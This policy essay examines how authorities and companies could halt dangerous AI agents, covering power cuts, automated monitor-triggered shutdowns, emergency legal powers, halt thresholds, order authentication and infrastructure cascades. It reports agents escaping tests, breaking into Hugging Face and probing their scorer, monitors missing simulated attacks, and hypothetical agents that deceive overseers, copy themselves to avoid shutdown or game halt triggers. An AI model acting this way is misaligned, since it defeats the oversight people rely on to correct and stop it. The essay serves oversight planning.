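Cutting the power is an appealing way to stop an agent because the agent cannot run without it. Colgan and colleagues conclude that this would be worth trying in a middle case, where a moderately dangerous system runs on identifiable hardware but nobody can or will shut down the software. The developer may be unwilling for commercial or legal reasons, or have no working controls. The system may have turned the developer's own monitoring and credentials against the developer, or the people involved may not agree in time that they have lost control. A capable agent could deliberately cause several of these failures by deceiving or threatening the people who would order a shutdown, so planners should not treat the failures as independent.

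The white paper identifies five ways an order to cut power could fail, including difficulty locating the agent, backup power at the site, and legal and institutional uncertainty. Locating the agent is hard because the agent program and the model may run in different buildings owned by different companies. Colgan and colleagues add that the agent may reach computers outside US jurisdiction. They also concede that cutting power probably won't work against an agent that can copy itself elsewhere faster than people can detect it and issue an order.

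Legal delays alone could use up the time available to cut an agent's power. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains that US grid rules do not anticipate such an urgent disconnection, and that an agent might copy itself while officials sought a court order.

Even a prompt order to cut grid power won't stop a data center that has backup power. Large data centers have batteries that take over at once and generators that can run for as long as they have fuel. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which data centers lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. Northern Virginia, which has the world's densest cluster of data centers, has had at least three broadly similar disturbances since 2024.

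PJM, the grid operator for 13 states, lost a record 3.8 gigawatts of demand on July 22, 2026, when a power line failed and data centers switched to their backup supplies, according to Howland (2026), in *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements*. Сизов (2026), in *Обвалена лінія електропередач виявила зростаючу проблему центру обробки даних зі штучним інтелектом*, gives early figures of about 3.1 gigawatts lost in roughly 30 seconds and another 11 minutes for the grid to settle. 404 Media reports that power flickered in homes from Washington to Chicago. Savalia (2026), in *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, connects the event to a smaller one in 2024 that NERC, the North American grid reliability body, investigated. PJ Media's *Another AI Nightmare for the Electrical Grid* (2026) describes a third, in February 2025, and claims that only quick action by the grid operator prevented severe damage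 to generators.

These events suggest that a utility may not be able to stop AI by cutting power. The grid lost a large load within seconds and households noticed, but the data centers had their own power. A government that disconnected many sites at once could cause the same disturbance while the models kept running. The US Energy Department relied on this independence during a heatwave in July 2026, when it told East Coast data centers to use their backup generators so that more grid power was left for air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*).

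Cutting grid power stops the computing only if someone also switches off the batteries and generators, which normally requires the building operator's cooperation. An operator willing to do that could instead shut down the relevant servers and spare the other tenants. An orderly shutdown would also protect the logs. Perez warns that a sudden loss of power may destroy or corrupt them. Cutting grid power is therefore a poor first choice even when it is lawful. It is most useful against a small, known site with weak backup power, or to support people already at the site.

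### OpenAI's automated shutdown

Somebody has to decide to use each of these sites, and agents can act faster than people can meet to decide. OpenAI changed its emergency procedures after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and Axios reports that the company's goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues." The procedure Axios describes still involves staff. An AI monitor reads the agent's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces while working, and alerts staff if something looks dangerous. They must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

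The half-hour rule is a sensible default because it leads to a pause when there is uncertainty. Half an hour is also a long time for a fast agent, which may be why OpenAI wants to remove the wait in severe cases. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI made this judgement after it had studied the attack.

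An automatic stop can act only on what its monitor detects. Axios reports that Anthropic tested a comparable monitor on 40 simulated attacks, with ten attempts to detect each one. The monitor missed 20 of the attacks on every attempt and caught only eight of the 40 every time. Perez adds that researchers consider readable reasoning a fragile source of evidence that may disappear. An automatic stop is worth having for the cases the monitor catches, but people still need a way to stop an agent that it hasn't flagged.

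### How often anyone has stopped a harmful system

Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms, to test how stops work in practice. He took 1,480 incidents from 2003 to 2026, set aside 80 to develop his method, and had two AI systems, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400 by what had stopped the AI system involved, or could have. He resolved their disagreements under rules fixed before he applied them to the full set, and decided the hard cases himself. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

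In 972 of these cases, or 80%, nothing stopped the system. Withdrawing a product after the harm was complete did not count as a stop. Of the 241 stops, 76 were private decisions, such as a developer withdrawing a product, 58 were agency orders and 41 came from courts. Platforms and cloud providers accounted for another 34, and the remaining 32 were technical cutoffs inside the system, the nearest thing to a kill switch.

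Perez found 972 cases in which nothing stopped the system. In 340 of them, somebody could have used an available stop but did not. In the other 632, a stop could have been in place but was not, usually because nobody had the legal authority to require one. Perez classed systems as agentic if they pursued a goal over several steps with little supervision. For these systems, the usual reason was a lack of technology, which accounted for 30 of the 35 agentic cases where a stop was possible but missing.

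That result supports building stop sites before an emergency, but fewer than half of the unstopped agentic incidents lacked a stop. The database had 120 agentic incidents, and people or safeguards stopped about 38 of them. Of the remaining 82 or so, 35 had no stop available and about 47 had one that nobody used.

The study has several weaknesses, which Perez largely acknowledges. The database contains only reported incidents, and a stop that prevented harm is less likely to appear, so the 80% failure rate does not apply to AI in general. The two systems agreed about 80% of the time on what had stopped an incident, but only about 60% of the time on whether a stop was feasible. Their judgements of a system's autonomy were among the least reliable. Perez checked 24 difficult cases on which they had agreed and changed five. He also applied a rule that classed harms from deepfakes and similar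 content as legal gaps, which raises the share of legal gaps.

Of the 30 agentic cases that lacked a technical stop, 15 involved vehicles, eight involved robots and only six involved software agents. This is the largest limitation of the evidence about agents in infrastructure, because six cases are too few to show how often a utility or a bank could stop its own software agents.

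## Who may order a halt, and on what evidence

A stop mechanism is useless if nobody feels entitled to use it. Perez describes an accident near Boston on February 27, 2026, in which a man fell at the bottom of a station escalator. His shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and none pressed the marked stop button. A transit employee eventually stopped the escalator, but the man died ten days later.

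Anyone present may press an escalator's emergency stop button, the danger is easy to see, and stopping is usually safe. None of this is true of a wide halt of AI agents. The utility in the crew example can suspend only its own agent. Making Anthropic withdraw Claude requires an official who has both the legal power to order it and enough evidence to use that power.

### Powers already in law

The European Union's AI Act sets out the most detailed powers, taken largely from the rules for recalling unsafe products. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include safety components in the supply of electricity, gas and water.

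Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the person overseeing one can bring it to a halt in a safe state through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". Perez objects that rules like this rarely specify who may stop the system, when, or what counts as a safe state.

Article 26(5) of the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring a halt. A deployer that has reason to think a high-risk system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, even when used as instructed, must suspend its use and inform the provider and the regulator. The deployer, as the organisation nearest the harm, makes this decision without waiting for an official to act. The duty might not cover a European utility's crew-scheduling agent, because software that plans repairs may not qualify as a safety component.

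Articles 79 to 83 give powers to national regulators. The main procedure works as follows:

1. A regulator with sufficient reason to think that a system presents a risk evaluates it.
2. If the system breaches the Act, the regulator orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it. The regulator sets the deadline, which can be no longer than 15 working days.
3. If the company fails to act, the regulator can restrict or ban the system in its own country.
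4. Other countries and the European Commission normally have three months to object. If anyone does, the Commission has six months to decide whether the measure was justified.

A regulator can set a deadline much shorter than 15 working days, but must finish its evaluation first. Regulators can also act against systems that a provider wrongly classed as not high-risk (Article 80) and systems that comply with the Act but are still dangerous (Article 82). Article 81 governs disputes between countries, and Article 83 covers formal faults such as missing markings.

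Only Article 93 applies to general-purpose models such as Claude. It lets the Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The high-risk provisions are of little use for now because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the duties on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

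Under South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the head of a central government ministry may request an "emergency shutdown" from whoever develops or provides an AI service, in order to prevent urgent harm to life or body. The recipient must comply unless it has a legitimate reason to refuse. This could be much faster than the European procedure, but it covers only physical harm, so it could not be used to stop agents that were emptying bank accounts.

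Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, in force since March 2026, gives developers and providers the first duty to act after a serious incident. They must fix, suspend or withdraw the system and notify the authorities, who can also demand a suspension.

The United States has no federal law of this kind. An executive order of June 2026 recognises the risks of agents but, as Perez points out, does not settle who may order a halt. A week later, the government relied on export controls when it acted against Anthropic.

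### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most detailed American proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a House bill that Congress has not passed. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on July 23 as H.R. 9917, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Lieu's office. The sponsors' July 13 draft sets out how it would work.

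Large AI companies would have to maintain the ability to stop a model from answering, cut off users, suspend suspicious accounts and shut the system down. The bill covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, and companies that earned at least $500 million from them in the previous calendar year. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, and after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Four kinds of event count, provided they happen outside structured testing:

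- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut a system down;
- unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
- a system hiding its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- loss of control, meaning that a system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

Sabotage, concealment and loss of control could each justify an order before anyone is hurt, but the incident must already have happened. If researchers found a hidden instruction that could take over every agent built on one model, and no attacker had used it yet, the Secretary could not order a halt, however likely an attack was.

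The bill may also miss new models. Read literally, it applies only if the company earned the money from the technology in the previous year, and Fable 5 had been public for three days when the government acted against it. The department could revise the definitions by rule. Rep. Ted Lieu has acknowledged, in an article posted by his office, that the bill as written would also not affect models that people can download and run on their own machines.

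A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has carried out the order. It has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request counts as refused. The company can also ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order, if it files within 60 days.

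Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, but under the draft, a violation caused by a technical defect does not count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. A company whose shutdown mechanism failed in an emergency might therefore avoid any fine by repairing it weeks later.

A government could abuse this power to punish a critic or help a rival company. The broad definition of loss of control makes abuse easier, since many ordinary malfunctions involve a system pursuing something nobody intended. The bill requires proportionate measures, a report to Congress and access to a court, but the official who issued the order decides the first appeal, and the court has no deadline to rule. It would be safer if an order expired after about three days unless a judge extended it. The government could still act at once, but it would soon have to produce its evidence.

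### California and the other bills

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a shutdown requirement in 2024 and revived the idea two years later. The bill, S.B. 1047, was titled the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. It would have required developers, before training a large model, to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown." Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings.

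Newsom signed an executive order on September 18, 2026, after agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from tests and attacked other organisations. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that the order gave state agencies until November 16 to recommend, among other things, how to require a kill switch. The order did not itself impose one, according to *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (CBS News, 2026).

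The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes recommendations, released on November 18, that would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and require companies to have verified procedures for containing their models. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) adds that the state would use this power when a company refused to contain its own system. The recommendations would also shorten the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. They have no legal force. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to put "real shutdown authority into law", but legislators cannot introduce new bills until December 7.

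Treating the state's power to order a halt as a backup makes sense when a company knows about the problem, because its engineers can act faster than officials, but it is less helpful when the company has not noticed what its agents are doing.

Two more federal bills, S. 5417 in the Senate and one from Representative Thomas Kean Jr. in the House, propose kill switches. Feldgoise and colleagues still listed both as proposals in mid-November. On November 19, three House members outlined a SAFE AI Act, which would give the government emergency authority over models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that neither this phrase nor California's "emergency" comes with an explanation of what evidence would be enough.

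### Instructions that a halt order needs

Like the existing rules Perez examined, the AI Kill Switch Act does not fully explain how to coordinate a stop or when operation may resume. It directs the department to consider, when writing general rules, the risk that a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, and it lists moving work to a backup system as a possible measure. But the draft does not require anyone to check that the backup works before the model is shut down.

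An order under the bill also has no expiry date and sets no fixed deadline for the company to carry it out. The bill gives the company no test it can pass to have the order lifted. The company can ask for reconsideration only in the first 48 hours, which is enough time to argue that the order was wrong but probably not to fix the fault. In the EU, a company can at least aim to bring its system back into compliance.

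If the Secretary ordered Anthropic to stop Claude on the night of the storm, the utility might learn of the order only when its scheduling agent stopped working. A better order would specify which functions to stop and which to leave running, the sequence of steps and the deadline for each, when the order lapses, and what evidence would end it sooner. Officials can draft most of this before an emergency, because the list of services that need warning changes little from one fault to another.

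### An attack stopped before anyone knew its source

The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face shows how little people may know when they have to decide. The company's defenders could block the intruder without knowing where it came from, because its presence in their systems was reason enough.

A government order would have required much more. An official would have had to know which company to address, and that took four more days to establish. Even then, the first public explanation was wrong. Perez recounts that OpenAI initially described a single system straying from its test, but investigations published on August 26 found that hundreds of agents had taken part. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how their automated scorer worked. An order based on the first account might have stopped one agent and left the rest running.

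The AI Kill Switch Act might not have helped even if OpenAI had identified its agents immediately. The attack began in a test, and the bill excludes events during structured testing. A lawyer could argue that the exclusion stopped applying when the agents escaped, but the draft is unclear on this.

The evidence needed depends on what the decision-maker wants to stop. A victim needs only signs of harm to block an intruder. An order to a model provider also requires evidence of the source, and an order to a whole sector requires some reason to think that many organisations share the fault. Feldgoise and colleagues suggest that officials ask where the incident originates, what the least disruptive way to stop it would be, who controls that measure, how to contact them, and how to check that it worked. Officials could compile the contact list in advance, but they will usually need to investigate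 to find the source of the incident.

Many officials lack the expertise to judge such evidence. Most people with that expertise work for the AI companies or for auditors who depend on those companies. Rif Saurous of the auditing nonprofit METR told California senators that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI developers. California's advisers suggest that the state could assign auditors itself and revoke the licences of those that lose their independence. Perez proposes a legal right of access to the evidence for regulators and independent evaluators. With both measures in place, an official could consult someone qualified who had already seen the system's records. The official would still have to weigh the danger against the harm of stopping the system, which is partly a political judgement.

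### Automatic triggers and deliberate escalation

Some faults develop too quickly for any official to review. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) recommends automatic triggers for accidents, and deliberate escalation for systems that work against human control.

In an accident, agents might interact faster than people can supervise and drain a shared resource, such as energy or the money available in a market. Disconnecting the agents from each other ends the problem, so a preset "circuit breaker" is enough. US stock exchanges have one that stops all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% from the previous day's close before 3:25 pm. Nobody has to decide that day whether the fall is justified, and traders know when the market will reopen.

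An adversarial system adapts to each measure taken against it, so Gruetzemacher recommends steps that people authorise one at a time and maintain until they have verified that the threat is gone. The mildest include closer monitoring and isolating particular systems. More severe incidents could justify shutting down networks or computing facilities, and the most extreme could justify cutting power to critical infrastructure despite catastrophic side effects. Relaxing the measures before removing the threat would undo any progress, so ending them automatically after 15 minutes would be dangerous.

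People may not know which kind of incident they face. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the two kinds can overlap and leaves detection and verification outside the framework. The OpenAI agents fit both descriptions. They began to coordinate without anyone intending it, as in an accident, but they also broke through controls and tried to evade their scorer. An adversary that knew the threshold for an automatic halt could stay just below it, or cross it on purpose to disable agents that were protecting a network.

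A more workable approach is to divide authority by the scope of the halt. Software can impose narrow, short stops whatever the cause, and people can decide on anything wider or longer. For example, a utility could program its work-order system to refuse bookings from its AI scheduling agent if the agent tried to move more than 20 crews in five minutes. A dispatcher would then have to approve any restart. If the cause was a bad update, the utility would lose a few minutes. If it was an attack, the dispatcher would have time to call for help before more crews left.

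### A worked threshold

Decision-makers can compare scopes by estimating the probability of serious harm (*p*), the harm the halt would avoid (*H*) and the cost of stopping (*C*). A simple rule is to halt when *p* × *H* > *C*, or equivalently when *p* > *C*/*H*.

As an example with invented figures, suppose a hidden instruction could hijack agents built on one model, and an attack would do $2 billion of damage. Halting every agent in the country would prevent all of the damage. Halting only that model would prevent 90%, because some private copies would keep running. Blocking only risky actions, such as changes to equipment settings, would prevent 75%.

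| Scope of the halt | Cost | Harm avoided | Halt if the probability exceeds | Expected net benefit at 5% | Expected net benefit at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky actions only | $10 million | $1.5 billion | 0.7% | $65 million | $290 million |
| One model | $60 million | $1.8 billion | 3.3% | $30 million | $300 million |
| All agents in the country | $400 million | $2 billion | 20% | −$300 million | $0 |

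Narrower halts need less evidence because narrowing a halt reduces disruption much more than it reduces protection. Nobody could estimate the exact probability that the danger is real, but a rough range may be enough. If experts put it between 1% and 10%, blocking risky actions is worthwhile throughout that range, halting the model only in the upper part, and halting every agent nowhere in it.

Passing the threshold does not make a halt the best choice. At a 20% probability of attack, the national halt breaks even, while halting one model has an expected net benefit of $300 million. In this example the national halt is never the best option, even if an attack is certain, because it costs $340 million more than halting one model and prevents only $200 million more damage.

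Officials need stronger evidence to order a halt when they don't know which model is flawed. Suppose they know that one of five equally popular models has the flaw, but not which one. Halting one at random would still cost $60 million but would avoid only a fifth as much harm on average, or $360 million, so the threshold rises from 3.3% to 16.7%. Halting all five would avoid $1.8 billion in harm at a cost of $300 million, so the threshold would also be 16.7%. Quickly identifying the flawed model could therefore justify a halt that officials would otherwise have to reject.

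Low thresholds cause many false alarms. If officials always halted the model at a probability of 3.3%, about 29 in 30 halts would be unnecessary. The rule already accounts for their direct cost, since thirty halts would cost $1.8 billion and the one necessary halt would save the same amount. But it leaves out the damage to trust, because operators who have been through several needless halts may be slower to obey the next one. If officials valued that loss at $30 million per halt, the threshold for stopping the model would rise to 5%. Blocking risky actions is a better first step, because a false alarm then costs $10 million and most work can continue.

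The arithmetic is least reliable for the most serious harms, because people disagree about how to put a price on deaths and no finite value of *H* fits a permanent loss of control. Writing down the estimates before an emergency would still show officials which ones they disagree about.

### Proving that an order is genuine

A forged stop order could shut down a hospital's or utility's agents without any need to break into their systems. The government's first approach to Anthropic in June was a telephone call, which an impostor with a cloned voice could imitate. The AI Kill Switch Act has no procedure for authenticating orders. A workable one might go like this:

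1. Before any emergency, the authority gives each company its public keys, which are codes for checking digital signatures, and the two exchange contact numbers.
2. The authority writes each order in a fixed format that includes the scope, the time of issue, an expiry time and a serial number.
3. Two officials sign it digitally. Each signature requires a secret key that only that official holds, so a thief with one key could not issue an order alone.
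4. The company's software checks both signatures and rejects any order that has expired or repeats an old serial number. This prevents an attacker from resending a genuine order from an earlier emergency.
5. For a wide halt, an employee also calls the authority on the number already on file.

Software can check the signatures almost instantly, but the telephone call could take several minutes, and the lines might be down. While it waits, a company can block risky actions on its own authority, since this does little harm if the order proves false, and delay the wider shutdown until someone confirms the order. An order to resume needs the same checks, because a forged one would restart a faulty agent.

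## How a halt spreads through services that depend on one another

A halt of AI agents can disrupt a hospital that uses none, because the companies that supply its electricity, deliver its goods and process its payments may use them. Officials choosing the scope of a halt therefore need a rough estimate of how far the disruption will spread. For more than two decades, researchers have used mathematical models and records of real breakdowns to study how far disruption spreads from power cuts and telephone failures.

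### Four kinds of dependency

A dependency runs in one direction. For example, a bakery needs electricity from a power station, but the power station doesn't need the bakery. Two services are interdependent when each needs the other.

*Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies* (Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly, 2001) sets out the standard classification of interdependencies into four kinds, which can overlap. Penn State World Campus reprints the definitions in a course on the infrastructure behind health care.

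Physical interdependency involves material goods. A railway brings coal to a power station, and the power station supplies the railway with electricity. An AI halt can disrupt such supplies indirectly. If a fuel distributor uses AI agents to plan its tanker routes, a halt could slow its deliveries and leave a hospital short of diesel for its generators, even though the hospital has never dealt with an AI company.

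Cyber interdependency involves information. The utility's crew-scheduling agent depends on Claude in this way because it receives only text from Anthropic. Claude's servers need electricity, so the utility and the model can depend on each other. This mutual dependence matters most when both have to restart.

Geographic interdependency arises when systems are in the same place. Rinaldi and his coauthors give the example of a power line and a fiber-optic cable hung under the same bridge. Neither depends on the other, but an explosion could cut both. Two rival AI companies may likewise rent space in the same data center. A utility that had chosen one as a backup for the other would lose both if officials cut the building's power.

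Logical interdependency covers all other links between services, and usually works through human decisions. For example, when gasoline is cheap, more people drive on holiday, which congests the roads. Similarly, when one model is halted, its users may rush to a rival and slow it down for its existing users, even if the two companies have no technical connection. Yu, Shin and colleagues (2024) note in *Logical interdependencies in infrastructure* that ways to measure such links remain under-explored. This gap matters when planning a halt, because much of the disruption could come from people's reactions to the news.

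*Time-based critical infrastructure dependency analysis for large-scale and cross-sectoral failures* (Stergiopoulos, Kotzanikolaou and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes a cascading failure, in which one infrastructure disrupts another, from a common-cause failure, in which one event disrupts several at once. In an escalating failure, a disruption in one place worsens an unrelated disruption elsewhere. A wide halt begins as a common-cause failure, because a single order stops agents in many organisations. Cascades follow as those organisations' customers lose services. If a storm has already brought down power lines, the halt also escalates the blackout by slowing the repair crews.

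### Why coupled networks can collapse suddenly

The best-known mathematical model of interdependence comes from Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*. They imagine two networks with the same number of nodes, such as power stations and the computers that control them. Each power station needs one particular computer and supplies that computer with electricity. The nodes within each network also have links to one another, placed at random. A failure then passes back and forth:

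1. Some power stations fail, and the computers that depend on them fail too.
2. The loss breaks the power network into separate pieces. The model assumes that only the largest piece keeps working.
3. Every computer paired with a station outside that piece goes down, which breaks up the computer network in turn.
4. Power stations paired with computers outside the largest remaining piece now fail, and the process repeats until nothing more breaks off.

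For very large networks with purely random links, the calculation reduces to one equation:

`w = s × (1 − e^(−kw))²`

Here *w* is the share of nodes still working at the end, *s* is the share that survived the initial failure, *k* is the average number of links per node, and *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. The expression in brackets is the probability that a surviving node is connected to the main working piece of its own network. It is squared because a node and its partner must both be connected. For a single network, the equation is the same without the square.

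Squaring the bracket makes a coupled pair much more fragile than a single network. If nodes average four links each, a single network keeps a working core until 75% of its nodes have failed, and the core shrinks gradually to nothing. A coupled pair collapses suddenly when the initial failure passes about 39%. Just before that point, 31% of the nodes still work, and just after it, essentially none do. Even with no initial failure, a coupled pair needs an average of about 2.45 links per node to have a working core, while a single network needs one.

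Buldyrev and colleagues also found that a few highly connected hubs protect a single network against random failures but make a coupled pair more fragile. A hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected node in the other. An AI provider with thousands of customers could be in this position if it relied on a small company to check its users' logins.

Buldyrev and coauthors later extended the model to one-way dependencies and to more than two networks, according to *A Survey of Interdependency Models for Critical Infrastructure Networks* (2017). Other researchers doubt that the model describes real infrastructure. *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* (2014) objects that failures in such models spread from a node to its neighbors, whereas cascades in real power grids follow different physical mechanisms. The paper argues that closer coupling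 between power and communications can sometimes reduce the risk of cascades, because better communication helps operators control the grid.

*Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2011) modelled networks based on two connected power grids in the southeastern United States. In the model, an overloaded node passes its load on to others. Adding some connections between the grids cut the chance of a large cascade in one of them by 70%, but adding too many raised it again.

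The results differ largely because links do different things in the two models. In Buldyrev's model, a node fails at once when it loses its partner. In the power-grid model, a node can also send excess load across a link. An agent program that works only with Claude depends on it in the way Buldyrev's model describes. One that can switch to another AI model can move its load there, but if thousands of agent programs switch to the same model on the same evening, that model becomes the next to overload. The warning about sudden collapse therefore applies best to services with a single supplier and no manual alternative. The 39% figure is not a usable threshold for any real sector.

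### A model for estimating losses

Planners who want a number for each sector can use the inoperability input-output model, which the engineer Yacov Haimes and colleagues adapted from an economic model of how industries buy from one another. It treats a service as partly working, where Buldyrev's nodes are either on or off. The equation is:

`q = A*q + c*`

- `q` lists the inoperability of each service, meaning the share of its normal function that it loses. Zero is normal operation and 1 is a complete stop.
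- `c*` lists the share that each service loses directly, before any effects from the others.
- `A*` is a table of coefficients. Each one gives the loss that a service suffers for every unit of function that another service loses.

As an illustration with invented figures, suppose officials halt all AI services. Payments lose 0.3 of their function directly, plus 0.05 times whatever hospitals lose. Hospitals lose 0.2 directly, because agents had been handling records and appointments, plus 0.1 times whatever payments lose. The two equations are:

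`payments = 0.3 + 0.05 × hospitals`

`hospitals = 0.2 + 0.1 × payments`

Substituting the second equation into the first gives payments = 0.31 + 0.005 × payments, so payments lose 0.31 ÷ 0.995, or about 0.31. Hospitals then lose 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.31, or about 0.23. The indirect effects raise the loss by about 4% for payments and 16% for hospitals. A plan based only on direct losses would be nearly right for payments but would leave hospitals short of staff.

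The result depends heavily on the coefficients. If they were 0.5 and 0.6 instead of 0.05 and 0.1, payments would lose 57% of their function and hospitals 54% from the same halt. Analysts usually estimate the coefficients from records of what industries buy from one another, but spending is a poor guide to dependence on AI. A hospital may spend little on the software that matches patients to their test results and still be unable to work safely without it.

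The equation also leaves out time. It gives the losses once all the effects have spread, which may take an hour or a month. In a dynamic version, each service moves a fixed fraction of the way from its current loss towards the predicted level in each period, and that fraction differs between services. If payments close half of the gap every hour and hospitals close a tenth, then after three hours payments have lost 26% of their function, close to their final level, while hospitals have lost only 6%. Officials could therefore end a three-hour halt before hospitals had lost most of the function that a longer halt would take away. *Dynamic Inoperability Input-Output Modeling of a System of Systems* (Clavijo Mesa, Di Maio and Zio, 2025) develops this approach for infrastructures that can be partly or fully inoperable.

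Two other omissions can make the estimate too high. Staff may find substitutes, such as taking payments in cash, but the coefficients stay the same. Buffers such as stocks of medicine also delay the harm. A pharmacy with four days of insulin can supply it normally until the fifth day and then not at all, and neither version of the model reproduces this pattern. The model is most useful for comparing two possible halts or finding which coefficient matters enough to measure.

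### What records of real failures show

Luiijf, Nieuwenhuijs and colleagues tested such models against news reports. Their 2009 paper, *Empirical Findings on Critical Infrastructure Dependencies in Europe*, looked for patterns in Europe using a database of more than 2,375 serious infrastructure incidents worldwide. The database had grown to more than 4,500 events by their follow-up, *Empirical findings on European critical infrastructure dependencies* (2010). Both studies found that fewer sectors start cascades than many models suggest, and that the press hardly ever reported failures passing back and forth between two infrastructures, the process central to Buldyrev's model.

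The same team took up the policy question in *The State and the Threat of Cascading Failure Across Critical Infrastructures* (van Eeten, Nieuwenhuijs and colleagues, 2011). They found that cascades were not rare, but followed a few one-way paths from energy and telecommunications, and that operators stopped most of them quickly. In their summary of the media evidence, Stergiopoulos and colleagues similarly report that failures often cross from one sector to another but rarely reach an infrastructure four or five steps from the source.

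A failure typically spreads to many services that depend directly on the failed one, but not much further, as happened after a flood in Rome in 2004. A broken pipe flooded a major telecommunications site, where the water knocked out the main power supply, stopped the backup generators from starting and damaged the batteries. Fiumicino airport closed its check-in, ticketing and baggage services. Banks and post offices had delays, a news agency had trouble sending data, and the city's electricity distributor lost its remote monitoring and control. All of these organisations depended directly on the flooded site.

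Cascades fade partly because each added step makes a chain of failures less likely. Stergiopoulos and colleagues estimate the likelihood of a chain by multiplying the likelihoods of its steps. If each step has a 50% chance of passing the failure on, a four-step chain has about a 6% chance of happening.

Because the data come from news reports, they probably understate hidden cascades and feedback. Journalists notice a closed airport more readily than a slow-moving fault between two companies' computers. The records in the follow-up study also end in June 2009, before most organisations moved their work to cloud providers.

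*When digital systems fail* (ITU, 2026), a study led by the UN's telecommunications agency, attributes up to 89% of the digital disruptions caused by natural hazards to knock-on effects and the rest to direct damage. This figure does not measure how far the effects spread, so it does not contradict the Dutch findings. Knock-on effects can account for most of the disruption even when cascades are short. In Rome, for example, every affected organisation outside the flooded building suffered a knock-on effect, but none was more than one step away.

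Van Eeten and colleagues concluded that their evidence weakened the case for more intrusive public oversight. Their reasoning applies poorly to a halt of AI agents. Most cascades probably stopped quickly because operators have had decades of power cuts and telephone failures in which to install generators and learn what to do. Few have had to work through the sudden loss of their agents. A national halt would also hit many sectors within minutes, so even failures that spread only one step would reach organisations from several sectors at once. A hospital that could manage without either its card terminals or its supplier's delivery agents might not manage without both. The main lesson for planners is to examine the first two or three steps of a cascade most closely.

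### Dependence on a few providers

Services that share a provider tend to fail together. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make this point in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* about institutions that rely on the same models, infrastructure or decision processes, but their analysis is conceptual and doesn't measure how many institutions share them.

Suppose each of ten hospitals has a 1% chance per year of losing its AI provider. Together they average one loss every ten years, whether they share a provider or each use a different one. If the providers are different and fail independently, the other nine hospitals can almost always take the patients, but if all ten share a provider, they lose it on the same day, about once a century, and have no other hospital in the group to send patients to.

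Shared software has the same effect as a shared provider. Klaver and Luiijf, in *Analyzing the Cyber Risk in Critical Infrastructures*, warn that a flaw in a popular application can make many organisations vulnerable at once. Their example is a flaw in Citrix, which companies use for remote access, that prompted a warning from the Dutch cyber security center. AI agents have a similar weakness, since nearly all the prominent agents that Staufer and colleagues indexed rely on one of three families of models.

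That index is among the better measurements of concentration, but it counts products, not the services that depend on them. Thirty agents built on three model families could be running in ten hospitals or ten thousand. Officials therefore can't use the index to estimate how many wards or control rooms halting Claude would affect.

Data centers are concentrated too. ITU counted more than 11,800 worldwide in early 2024, about 40% of them in the United States, and describes them as a blind spot in research on digital risk. A fire at one OVHcloud site in Strasbourg in 2021 disrupted about 3.6 million websites. Industry standards cover the safety of individual buildings but not failures that spread between them. For example, when one site shuts down in a heatwave, moving its work elsewhere can overload the remaining sites.

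Counting suppliers at only one layer can hide a shared dependency. Suppose six hospitals in a city buy their agents from three companies, with each company supplying two hospitals. The failure of one company would affect two hospitals, but if all three companies build their agents on Claude, halting that model would affect all six. A regulator therefore needs separate figures for agent programs, models and cloud companies, and needs to know which combinations are in use.

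### Building a dependency map

A dependency map records which services need which others, and how soon they would suffer without them. Bloomfield, Popov and colleagues (2017), in *Preliminary interdependency analysis*, recommend working in two phases, beginning with a qualitative description and adding numbers afterwards. For a halt of AI agents, the work could go like this:

1. Each organisation lists the services it must keep running, such as a hospital's supply of medicines, and what each one needs over the next few days.
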